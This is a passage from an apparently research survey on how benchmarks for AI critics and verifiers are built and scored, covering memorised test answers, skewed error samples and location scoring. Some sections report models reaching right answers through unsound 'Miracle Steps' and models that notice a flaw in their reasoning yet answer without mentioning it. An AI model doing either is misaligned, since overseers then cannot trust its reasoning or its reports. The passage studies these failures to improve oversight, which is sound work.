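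The same study checked 400 answers from EVOUNA, an existing set whose labels record whether each answer matches the reference list. It estimates that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect were factually correct, and about 4% of those labelled correct were factually wrong. Feng and colleagues were studying how to grade answers, but if someone built a critique benchmark from these labels, a perfect critic would approve 96% of the answers labelled correct and reject 70% of those labelled incorrect, for a Balanced F1 of about 81.

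### Critiques that carry their own evidence

Answer keys exist for mathematics problems with short answers, programs with tests and multiple-choice questions. Reference critiques can also cover proofs and reports, but only where experts have already found the faults. An overseer most needs a critic for work whose faults nobody has yet found. Results on work with a key are relevant to such work only if critics behave similarly on both kinds.

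A benchmark can do without a list of faults by making the critic prove each fault it claims. In *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025), models have to find an input on which a failed submission to the programming site Codeforces gives the wrong result, and their answers are checked by running code. For example, if a program looks for the largest number in a list but starts its comparison at 0, the list "−3, −5" would be enough, because the program would return 0 instead of −3. The critic gets credit for any real fault it can demonstrate. Models often failed at this, even when given a correct solution. The method works only for claims that code can check, and it still requires a way to determine the right result.

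*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* generalises the idea to claims that a person or a model can check. It defines a critique as a claim and a witness, where a witness certifies an error and can be checked from a local excerpt of the answer. A witness could be a counterexample to a lemma or a wrong step in the algebra. Within a fixed budget, a verifier upholds the critique, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. The definition requires the verifier never to uphold an invalid witness. A critique is valid if the verifier upholds it.

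A critic can claim that an answer is incorrect, that it is too obscure to check within the budget, or that the question has no clear meaning. An answer is "critique-resilient" if no critic in a given group makes a valid claim of either of the first two kinds. This standard of correctness replaces agreement with the answer key.

In the first stage of the procedure, a model writes a question and its answer, and every other model tries to find fault with them. A single upheld critique eliminates the question. In the second stage, the other models answer the surviving questions, and the model that wrote each question must accept or challenge each answer. The two models can debate a challenge for up to five turns each, and then the uninvolved models vote on it. If the vote isn't unanimous, people with advanced degrees decide.

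In one case, an answer gave the formula for the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, which uses a sum of squares, but called it the trace norm, which uses a sum of absolute values. The critic quoted the formula and named the right norm. Anyone who knows the two definitions can check the correction without reading the rest of the answer. One judge, GPT-3.5, wrote that the critique was valid but voted against it, so the vote wasn't unanimous.

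The experiment used eight models and 44 areas of mathematics, which produced 352 questions and 2,464 possible pairings of a question with an answering model. About 77% of the pairings passed the first stage. The models that wrote the questions challenged 618 answers. The models' votes upheld 566 of these challenges, and 44 were referred to people. Including preliminary runs, people decided 186 claims in about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour per claim.

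A statistical model then turns the results into scores. The probability that model b's answer to a question by model a survives is

1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ))

where β is b's strength at answering, α is a's strength as questioner and critic combined, and δ is how much harder this question is than a's average one. The answering scores had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with results on three mathematics competitions. That is reasonable evidence that the procedure measures mathematical ability without a key, though with only eight models of very different strength, most sensible tests would agree on much of the order.

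The rankings also barely changed when weak models took over the decisions that people had made. But people had decided only 44 of about 1,900 results, so even a bad judge could hardly have changed the rankings.

An answer that survives may still be wrong. The researchers estimated how often this happens by having GPT-5.4 compare pairs of surviving answers to the same question. The answers contradicted each other in 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%), so at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. The contradiction rate was 14.5% to 18.3% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of frontier models. But two answers that share a mistake don't contradict each other, so agreement between frontier models can't rule out shared errors.

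The scoring rules partly improve on verdict scores as a measure of critique ability. If an answer is wrong but the critic misidentifies the error, the attack fails, so the critic earns nothing for a lucky verdict. However, an attack that names one real error and one invented one still succeeds in full. Judges may reject critiques that make too many claims, but the final scores don't measure precision.

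The design also needs work whose errors can be proved with a short piece of evidence. It excludes subjective judgements and some claims that something exists. A policy report that ignores the best alternative may contain no single passage that proves the omission matters.

The largest gap is that the procedure gives no score for critique. When an answer survives, the question may have been easy, or the critic may have missed an error. The author should get a lower score for writing questions in the first case and a lower score for criticism in the second, but the result of the game doesn't show which case applies. The researchers therefore merged the two skills into α. They note that disagreements between critics about the same answer could help to separate the two skills, because if one critic proves an error that another accepted, the difference can't come from the question.

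## Test questions that critics have already seen

A critic can reach a correct verdict without checking the work or solving the problem if it remembers the answer from training. This can happen when the training data contains test material, a problem called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test material gets into the data. Text collected from the web includes public benchmark files, as well as blog posts that work through benchmark problems. The question-and-answer sets used later in training may contain items similar to those in the test, and some developers deliberately include test items to raise their models' scores.

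Contamination doesn't require an exact copy of a test question. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two language models, used a model to compare training samples with benchmark questions. The contamination labels covered near-verbatim copies, paraphrases, and other problems whose solution gives the benchmark's answer. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which altered or partly masked test examples raised scores almost as much as unaltered ones.

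### What can leak

An item in a critique benchmark has more parts than an exam question, and a leak of each part would probably have a different effect:

| Leaked material | What a critic could do with it | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | Recognise the problem and perhaps solve it more easily | A small rise |
| The question and its right answer | Compare the remembered answer with the solution's last line | Better verdicts, but little help with location or explanation |
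| The flawed solution without its label | Find the text familiar, and perhaps more plausible | Uncertain, and possibly a fall |
| The label or reference critique | Repeat the verdict, and perhaps the location and explanation | A rise in every score the leak covers |

A model can produce critique C of the coin solution from a remembered answer alone, but to produce critique A from memory, it would need to have seen an explanation of that particular mistake.

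Models can memorize wrong answers too. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a test in which commercial models had to fill in a missing wrong option in a multiple-choice question. They often reproduced it exactly. A model that has memorized a question in this much detail may well have memorized which option is right.

### New solutions to old questions

Benchmark makers usually have models write new solutions for critics to judge, but they often take the questions from older public datasets:

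| Benchmark | Sources of its questions |
|---|---|
| CriticBench, by Lin and colleagues | GSM8K, MATH, AQuA, TabMWP, CSQA, AmbigNQ, StrategyQA, HotpotQA, MBPP, HumanEval, and five task sets from BIG-Bench |
| RealCritic, by Tang and colleagues | GSM8K, MATH, College Math, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, GPQA-diamond, ARC-Challenge, MMLU-STEM |
| ProcessBench, by Zheng and colleagues | The test sets of GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH |
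| JudgeReva, the test of paired answers by Li and colleagues | MedQA, GSM8K, TruthfulQA, and law, science and logical-fallacy questions, mostly from MMLU |

All four benchmarks use GSM8K, and three use MATH. Both datasets date from 2021, so their questions and answers could easily be in the training data of any model trained since then.

If a benchmark uses newly written solutions to familiar questions, a critic is unlikely to have seen the text it reviews, at least until the benchmark is released. But the critic may still remember a question's answer and compare it with the solution's final answer, just as a critic that solves the question itself can compare its own answer.

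Suppose a re-solving critic solves half of the problems, and its wrong answers match a flawed solution's answer 20% of the time. It approves 50% of the sound solutions and rejects 90% of the flawed ones, which gives it a Balanced F1 of 64. Now suppose it also remembers the answers to 60% of the problems it can't solve. It then has the right answer to 80% of the problems, so it approves 80% of the sound solutions and rejects 96% of the flawed ones. Its Balanced F1 rises to 87, although it is no better at solving problems or checking steps.

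ProcessBench's official score limits the advantage of having seen a question before, because a critic must also identify the first faulty step. A critic that remembers the answer can tell that a solution with a different answer has an error somewhere, but not where. Remembering the answer would still help it approve solutions with no errors.

### Evidence that models recall answers

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a small Qwen3 model, trained with rewards for correct final answers, reached the right answer through unsound reasoning. They use the term "Miracle Step" for a point where the reasoning breaks down and the correct expression suddenly appears without a valid derivation.

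One problem is to find all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy a complicated equation. The model tried two pairs, and both failed. It then wrote down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, and checked it only for n = 1. A critic that remembered this pair could approve the solution because its final answer is right, even though most of the proof is missing.

To see whether the model could produce answers without reasoning, Mang and colleagues made it output only a final answer and collected its 64 most likely candidates. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. For problems whose solutions contained Miracle Steps, the figure was 83%, compared with 63% for problems whose solutions contained other kinds of unsound reasoning.

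These percentages aren't rates of memorization. A list of 64 candidate answers can include the right one by estimation, whereas a critic has to settle on one answer. For a problem whose answer is 809, the candidates also included 807, 808 and 810, which looks more like estimation than recall. The annotators recorded only 21 Miracle Steps among 131 flaws, so if the 83% comes from those cases, the difference from 63% could be due to chance. Mang and colleagues consider memorization a likely contributor but acknowledge that the evidence is correlational.

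In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found much stronger evidence of memorization. They gave models the beginning of a test problem and checked whether the models could complete it. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and correctly answered 7, although nothing in the opening words suggests 2²⁴.

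Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly reproduced the rest of the problem in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. The rates for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, the Qwen model reproduced the rest of none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

However, models don't always memorize old questions. The same Qwen model completed only one of 272 problems from Minerva Math, which was also public before the model's release. RealCritic includes both MATH and Minerva Math, so a single average could combine questions a critic has memorized with questions it has never seen.

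### Tests on judges and verifiers

Few studies directly test for contamination in benchmarks for critics, judges or verifiers. Mang et al. and Wu et al. tested models as solvers, so their results don't show how often a critic uses a remembered answer.

One exception concerns RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model (a model that scores answers) gives the better of two answers the higher score. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, learned that about 5,000 prompts in their training data might overlap with RewardBench. They removed the matching pairs and retrained two models. The scores should have fallen if the overlap had inflated them, but they rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for one model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the other. Removing the few remaining matches made almost no further difference.

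This result is reassuring about shared prompts but provides little evidence about leaked labels. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs expressed different preferences from RewardBench's. If so, training on them would have lowered the scores. The underlying language models may also have seen RewardBench material before this training began.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judge models follow a supplied reference answer when it conflicts with what they learned in training. They told 13 models to grade answers to factual questions against a reference, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. A judge that followed its instructions would then accept answers that matched the wrong reference.

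When the reference answer was replaced with a random one, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Half of the answers matched the reference, so a judge that rejected every answer would have scored 50%. Most of the judges' errors were rejections of answers that matched the new reference. When the replacement was the judge's own mistaken belief, the drop in accuracy nearly disappeared, which suggests that prior knowledge caused it.

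Some random replacements were absurd, and a judge might reasonably have treated them as mistakes. But GPT-4o still lost 22 points on the science questions when the replacements were plausible. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any condition, so newer models may be much less prone to this. The study involved general knowledge rather than leaked test items. It is evidence that memory can override the text a judge is supposed to use, but neither it nor the RewardBench test measures how much contamination raises critique scores.

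### Altered questions

Changing a question so that its old answer becomes wrong can expose a critic that relies on memory. If the coin problem asks for fewer than three heads instead of fewer than two, only HHH fails the condition, and the answer changes from 1/2 to 7/8.

The flawed solution to the original problem gave exactly that answer. With its wording adjusted to match the new question, it is sound. A critic that remembers 1/2 would reject it:

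| Question | Solution's answer | Right verdict | Verdict from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than two heads | 1/2 | Correct | Correct |
| Fewer than two heads | 7/8 | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Fewer than three heads | 7/8 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Fewer than three heads | 1/2 | Incorrect | Correct |

The critic gets both original items right and both altered items wrong. A critic that memorized RealCritic's label for the 7/8 solution would also wrongly reject it after the change. But a critic that solved the new problem itself would get all four verdicts right, so this test can distinguish remembering from solving, but it can't distinguish solving the problem from inspecting the solution.

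*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to solvers. It took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH and made two altered versions of each, both with new answers. The simple version needed the same method as the original, while the hard version needed a different one.

In one original problem, three of ten people around a table are chosen, and the solver must find the probability that they are sitting together. There are 120 possible groups, 10 of them consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in order, and the solver must find the probability that the second speaker sits next to both the first and the third. Of 720 possible orders, 20 qualify, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1/12 in the published example. It failed 10 of 20 attempts, and Huang and colleagues attributed three of the failures to memory of the original.

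A model may score lower on altered questions because they are harder, rather than because it remembers the originals. OpenAI's o1-mini fell from 94.3% on the originals to 78.5% on the hard versions, but scored 95.0% on the simple ones, so its high score on the originals can't have depended much on remembered final answers. By contrast, MetaMath-13B, which was trained on material derived from MATH's training problems, fell from 32.3% on the originals of those problems to 7.3% on the simple versions. On problems from MATH's test set, it scored 5.2% on the originals and 7.8% on the simple versions.

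The simple versions are the better model for a critique benchmark because they change the answer but keep the difficulty about the same. A benchmark maker would need new solutions to both versions, some sound and some flawed, with the old answer among the flawed ones.

Counting how often a model returns the old answer is a more specific test for memorization than measuring a drop in accuracy, but it can also mislead. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reversed problems by supplying the original answer and asking for one of the original numbers. Models gave the old answer in 2.9% of attempts on reversed MATH-500 problems, 1.1% on reversed problems from a 2024 competition and 0.4% on those from the same competition in 2025. This trend fits memorization, since older problems have had more time to spread. However, the reversed question contains the old answer, so a model could copy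 it without having memorized the original problem. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, not conclusive.

Models may also assume that an unfamiliar detail is a typo. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) added an instruction to the prompt to rule this out, but scores on subtly modified elementary problems still fell by more than 45% on average. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and found that models gave the standard answers more often than chance would explain. Neither result requires a leaked test item, because a model can rely on a familiar pattern or rule without having seen the question. Such reliance is still a reason to distrust a critic's verdicts on unusual work.

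### Recent and private questions

Hard2Verify uses recent questions. Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from ten mathematics competitions held in 2024 or later, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, excluding any that needed a picture. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem. After removing unsuitable responses, such as those with a few long, dense steps, the team kept 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Annotating them took more than 500 hours.

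Most of the items are open-ended, which helps prevent critics from just comparing final answers, but 21.5% aren't. The competitions also publish official solutions, and a critic that has memorized one may detect a missing argument more easily, as GPT-5.5-Pro did when given a human solution to an open problem.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score individual steps, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. Hard2Verify has harder problems, solutions by stronger models, and a more rigorous standard for justifying each step, so it would be wrong to attribute the 41-point gap to contamination.

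Using recent questions helps less as new models are trained. Hard2Verify's problems, solutions and labels are all public, so models trained after its release may have seen them. *RewardBench 2* (2025) has the same limitation. About 70% of its prompts were unpublished requests from real users, and the paper reports a check for overlap with 20 other tests, but it also describes a plan to release the data.

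A private test set stays useful longer than a public one, provided its questions are private too. According to Tang and colleagues, Luo and colleagues never released their CriticBench. This protects its solutions and labels, but its questions come from public datasets whose answers anyone can download. Even a fully private set may leak if its makers send the items to a company's servers to test a model. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty labels.

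### Before and after a training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends. Comparing the model's results on questions from before and after that date can reveal contamination without access to the data. Wu and colleagues' results allow this comparison for AIME, an American competition that sets 30 problems a year. Qwen2.5-Math-7B came out between the 2024 and 2025 competitions. Given 60% of each problem, it completed the text exactly for six problems from 2024 and none from 2025.

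For critics, the comparison needs a control, because the newer items may be harder. One option is a second critic whose cutoff comes before both sets of questions. If A is the critic that may have seen the old questions, B is the control, and F is Balanced F1, then

estimated effect = (F(A, old) − F(A, new)) − (F(B, old) − F(B, new))

Suppose critic A may have seen the old test items and critic B has not. On new items, A's score falls from 80 to 65 and B's from 60 to 50. B's drop suggests that the new items are about 10 points harder, so contamination could explain the other 5 points of A's drop. This estimate assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both scores by the same amount. That is doubtful if one critic is much stronger, so B should be as close to A in ability as possible.

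The dates must be those of the questions, not of the solutions or the benchmark's release. ProcessBench came out in late 2024, but its GSM8K questions were already three years old. Developers don't always disclose a cutoff for every stage of training. Other ways of detecting contamination have limits too. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no method worked consistently across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training.

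## Which errors the tests contain

Even a test made entirely of new, private questions contains only some of the errors a critic could meet. Those errors are a sample, and a score on them is weak evidence about other errors unless the sample resembles the work people want checked. Benchmark makers get their errors from four main sources, and each tends to skew the sample:

| Source of errors | Example | Likely skew |
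|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by weaker models | The Qwen and Llama solutions in ProcessBench | Too many obvious slips and contradictions |
| Mistakes by strong models | The GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solutions in Hard2Verify | Closer to current work, but soon out of date |
| Errors inserted on purpose | The answer pairs by Li and colleagues | Only errors that the person or model inserting them thought of |
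| Faults found in real use | The retracted papers in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* | Only faults that somebody noticed and reported |

An author may also hide errors deliberately, choosing the kinds that reviewers are least likely to notice.

### Weak and strong authors

The strength of the model that wrote the work greatly affects how many errors a critic catches. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues had each of 15 models judge answers from all 15, which gave 225 pairings. Each model answered every problem 64 times, and the critics judged eight of those answers, half of them wrong where possible. The researchers compared rejection rates only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. Otherwise, strong models' errors might have looked harder to catch simply because they came from harder problems.

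Most critics approved most right answers, whichever model wrote them. But nearly all critics rejected far fewer wrong answers when stronger models wrote them, in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. In mathematics, for example, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. The trend persisted when the team tried reasoning models, a much larger open model and other prompts. Another model checked the solutions for surface-level errors, such as self-contradictions, and found fewer in those by stronger models.

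A benchmark maker can therefore change a critic's score a lot by changing which models write the wrong answers. If four fifths of the wrong answers came from Llama-3.1-8B and the rest from Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-72B would reject about 58% of them. With the proportions reversed, it would reject about 27%.

The choice of which models write the answers can also exaggerate the difference between two critics. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter out wrong mathematics answers. GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the models writing the answers got stronger, and on answers from the strongest models, neither filter raised the share of right answers by more than about 10 percentage points. A test built from weak models' mistakes could make GPT-4o look well worth its extra cost to someone who needs to check a strong model's work.

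These percentages describe models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models probably catch more of the same errors. But the work they have to check also comes from newer models, so a test built from old errors will tend to overstate how well they can critique it.

### Errors inserted on purpose

The benchmark *FLAWS* (2025) inserts errors into scientific papers automatically, because benchmarks built from real retractions often need people to identify each error by hand.

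In 2024, McAleese and colleagues tested code critics on both inserted and natural bugs. To make the inserted bugs, contractors edited code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as though they had caught it in a code review. They were also asked to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The natural bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, in code that a human rater had scored poorly because of a clear fault.

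The inserted bugs were more severe on average than the natural bugs and harder for people to catch. But the set included only natural bugs that a person had already caught, so this difference doesn't show that natural bugs are generally easy to catch.

Raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but only 63% of the time on natural ones. A version of OpenAI's critic trained only by reinforcement learning missed far fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT did. By a rough extrapolation, matching it with a larger model alone would have taken about 30 times as much computing power in pre-training. On natural bugs, however, this critic could be less thorough than ChatGPT.

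The kind of bug may not be the main reason for this. McAleese and colleagues point out that their critic was more cautious than ChatGPT about reporting problems and had received less training. The critic had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. Most of the critic's training examples contained inserted bugs, so what it learned from them must have carried over to natural bugs to some extent. Still, McAleese and colleagues list the difference between inserted and natural errors as a key limitation, and suggest training models to insert more realistic errors.

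A later study, *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), inserted errors that closely matched natural ones, at least in multiplication. It took 100 of a model's faulty calculations, cut each off just before the first wrong step, and generated 10,000 artificial wrong steps to put there. Nearly all of the model's real errors appeared among the artificial ones, often with high probability. Yet training on such errors failed to make models correct themselves. The study didn't examine tests of critics, but it gives reason to doubt that errors that look the same will always have the same effect. Multiplication is also an unusually easy case because a wrong step is a short string of digits, and there is no comparable way to list the mistakes a psychologist might make in a paper.

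The percentage of errors a critic catches also depends heavily on which model inserted them. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o create most of their flawed answers, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 create another set. Judges scored up to 40 points lower on Claude's set, although the errors in the two sets had similar ratings for subtlety. The judges' rankings stayed much the same in four of the five conditions the researchers could compare, so inserted errors may still be a reasonable way to rank critics on a given kind of error.

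### Missing information

Most critique benchmarks contain errors that a critic can point to, such as a wrong number or a false statement. But work can also be faulty because it omits something. A medical answer may not mention which patients a drug is dangerous for, and an AI agent on a long task may never run the test that would have revealed its mistake. A critic can't find these omissions by checking each sentence, because every sentence may be true.

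Li and colleagues tested for this by deleting one essential condition from an answer, such as a legal exception or a warning about when not to use a treatment. The seven judges' ranking for noticing omissions was nearly the reverse of their ranking for noticing invented facts (rank correlation −0.86). With so few judges, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.98. Most judges also scored above 90% on most parts of the full test, so small differences decided many of the ranks.

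On the study's 245 harder pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge overall. It chose correctly on 92.4% of the pairs with an invented fact, but on only 59.2% of those with an omission, where it ranked sixth of seven.

Choosing these pairs based on the judges' mistakes could distort the comparison, so the team built another hard subset without using those mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was again the best overall, at 76.3%, but scored 36.7% on omissions. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini did best on omissions, with 56.7% and 51.7%, though they were among the three worst judges overall.

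Random guessing would score 50% on these pairs, so the two top-scoring judges may have had little skill at spotting omissions. The other five mostly preferred the answer with the missing condition, possibly because of how the team made the pairs harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro added a minor flaw to the better answer and one or two true statements to the worse one, so a judge that considered only what each answer included had good reason to prefer the worse one.

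Omissions also proved difficult for AI reviewers in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), which planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found the first set of errors too easily, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting text as well as altering it. One deletion removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

The best of the 11 systems, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the final 100 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed the statements about whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported all their measures. A careful reviewer would ask about both, because without those statements a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried several analyses and published the one that worked.

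Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and caught 71 errors, but nobody checked how many of the other comments were right. Litvak also did not examine every planted error by hand, so a few of the 100 may be invalid.

### Faults in the task itself

A solution can follow correctly from a question that makes no sense. *MMPCBench* tests whether models object to such questions without being told to look for faults. Its 3,146 items include contradictory statements, missing images and questions that nobody could answer from the evidence given. One item pairs a question about the name of a structure at the base of the skull with a geometric diagram. GPT-5.2 confidently named a structure, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out the mismatch and asked for clarification.

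On average, the 14 models pointed out the flaw in 33.2% of the items. They did best on questions that were impossible to answer and worst on vague or ambiguous wording. The average therefore depends on how many items of each type the benchmark contains. Its makers chose those numbers to cover the types, not to match how often real users make each mistake.

The 33.2% probably understates how well the same models would do as critics, because nobody had asked them to criticise anything and a model that silently corrected a flaw got no credit. But the benchmark scores only flawed inputs, so it can't penalise needless objections.

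For five of the models, the researchers could also examine the reasoning before the response. On average, the reasoning identified the flaw in 47% of the items, but the final response did so in only 28%. A model can thus score low on faulty tasks either because it misses the flaw or because it notices the flaw and answers anyway. A critic asked to check a solution could have the same problem if it treats the question as beyond criticism.

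### Errors in real research papers

Collections of real errors also have gaps. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* contains 91 errors from 83 papers. According to *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), problems with images, such as duplicated figures, make up a large part of that collection. The Google team wanted to test reasoning, so it kept only errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science, which left 29 errors in 26 papers. The team concluded that a single call to a language model would have caught more than half of these, but this result has little bearing on how well a model would notice a duplicated figure or a badly designed experiment.

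Making a test fair can also remove errors that matter to an overseer. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) started from 6,018 papers that their authors had withdrawn because of critical errors. Many withdrawal notices were too vague to use, and screening with language models reduced the set to 2,190. The researchers then excluded errors that a reader was unlikely to detect from the manuscript alone, such as a bug in the code or unreliable raw data. It would be unfair to blame a critic that sees only the manuscript for missing these errors. But someone deciding whether to believe a research claim needs to know about them, and a high score on the remaining errors doesn't show that the critic would catch them.

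In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) went back to inserting errors, but controlled their type and severity. They put 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors involved mathematics, numbers, citations or general issues ranging from typos to contradictions between the abstract and the main text. To estimate how often reviewers raised false alarms, the team also gave them an unaltered copy of each paper.

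Detection rates for the same type of error differed greatly between the two fields. With a long, detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 18% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 58% of those in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the gap reflects models' better knowledge of the machine-learning literature. General knowledge of the field was also enough to detect 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics.

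Another possible cause is that different models inserted the errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in astrophysics and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the rest. The results from Li and colleagues suggest that changing the model that inserts the errors can affect scores a lot. However, a system that always looked up the cited papers scored about the same in both fields (47% and 53%), which fits the explanation based on knowledge.

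The benchmark leaves out missing controls, weak experiments and the importance of findings because they are hard to grade objectively. Human reviewers spend much of their effort on these issues, so even a perfect score would reflect only part of what reviewing a paper requires.

### Bugs in real code changes

For code, a project's history can supply natural errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collects bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed, and traces each one to the pull request that introduced it. The resulting benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects. In half of the tasks, a human reviewer caught the bug before the change was merged, and in the other half somebody reported it after the merge.

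The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those found later, counting only its top five comments. All ten models did worse on the bugs found later. Reviewers had originally missed those bugs, which makes them more like the ones a human overseer needs help finding. A benchmark built only from reviewers' comments would leave them out and overstate the models' ability.

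It might also rank some models differently. Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.6 Sol 70.0% to 65.6% on bugs people had caught in review, but trailed it 46.6% to 49.0% on bugs found later. With 500 tasks in each half, the second difference could easily be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues also tested four models on 800 tasks from two very large private projects at one company, where performance fell by up to 25.5%. Models found bugs more easily when the changed lines alone were enough to reveal them. Those lines were enough for 46.1% of the open-source bugs but only 22.8% of the company's, and this difference explained about a fifth of the drop. Large changes were also harder to review. By contrast, critics in the 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues saw short pieces of code and couldn't look at other files.

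CRBugBench is much closer to the work that overseers now face, although it still includes only bugs that somebody eventually found. The researchers checked 40 bugs by hand and judged 37 to be valid, so some of the benchmark's labels are probably wrong.

### How the mix of errors can reverse a ranking

A critic's overall detection rate is an average of its rates on each type of error, weighted by how common that type is in the test. For a test with only invented facts and omissions, let p be the share of omissions. Then

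overall rate = (1 − p) × rate on invented facts + p × rate on omissions

On the subset that Li and colleagues built independently of the judges' mistakes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 80.8% on invented facts and 36.7% on omissions. Llama-3.3-70B scored 56.4% and 56.7%. Different mixes of the same two types would give these overall rates:

| Share of omissions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
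| 20% | 72% | 56% |
| 55% | 57% | 57% |
| 67% | 51% | 57% |

Claude leads by 16 points in the first row and trails by about 5 in the last, though the models are the same in both. The exact point where the lead switches is uncertain because the rates come from only 39 invented facts and 30 omissions.

Two critics with nearly the same overall score can have different strengths, so their ranking can depend on which errors a test contains. In the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with the detailed prompt caught 61.3% of the errors, and the coding agent Claude Code caught 61.0%. GPT-5.5 was better on general issues (72.7% against 55.6%) and Claude Code on numbers (91.1% against 79.5%). If half of the errors had been general issues, with the rest split evenly among the other three types, GPT-5.5 would have led by about 65% to 59%. If half had been numerical instead, Claude Code would have led by about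 71% to 68%. The rates for each error type are imprecise because each is based on only about 45 errors.

Choosing the right weights requires knowing how common each type of error is in real work. Counting the errors that reviewers report would give too little weight to the types they usually miss. Litvak suggests correcting the counts by dividing the number of errors found of each type by the detection rate for that type. Suppose reviewers report 40 invented facts and 10 omissions, so that omissions make up 20% of the total. If they catch 80% of invented facts but only 10% of omissions, the work probably contained about 50 invented facts and 100 omissions. Omissions would then make up 67% of the errors, and Llama would be the better choice in the table.

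The correction needs a detection rate for each type of error, which would have to come from a test with known errors. It also fails for any type that reviewers never catch, because scaling up a count of zero still gives zero. Litvak thinks the method probably won't work yet for this reason. Until somebody measures the mix of error types, a benchmark can at least report a separate detection rate for each type, so that people can weight the rates to suit their own work.

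## Scoring the location, explanation and correction of errors

The detection rate for each type of error still depends on what counts as a detection. Several benchmarks require more than a correct verdict and score where the critic locates the error, how it explains the error or how it corrects it.

### Location and reason

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MR-GSM8K*, scored three parts of a critique at once. The critic reads one of about 3,000 solutions to school mathematics problems, all written by a small model. It must say whether the solution is correct, give the number of the first faulty step and explain the fault. The explanation counts only if the verdict and the step are both right. The combined score is

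MR-Score = w₁ × max(0, MCC) + w₂ × location accuracy + w₃ × reason accuracy

The last two terms are shares of the flawed solutions. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures how well the verdicts agree with the labels. On a set with equal numbers of sound and flawed solutions, it equals (a + r − 1) / √(1 − (a − r)²), where a and r are the acceptance and rejection rates used earlier. It is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guesses. Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 reproduce the published scores.

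Explanations need their own score because a model can locate an error correctly and still explain it wrongly. In one problem, Christina invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. The solution correctly calculates that she needs 12 bags, but then adds the no-show fraction and ends up with 12.25. Claude 3 Sonnet correctly identified that step as the error, but its explanation was wrong. According to the explanation, the solution should have subtracted 1/4 from the number of guests before multiplying by 0.75, which would give about 11.8 bags.

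Such cases were common. In a separate comparison, experts and GPT-4-Turbo each graded the explanations of critics that had found the right step:

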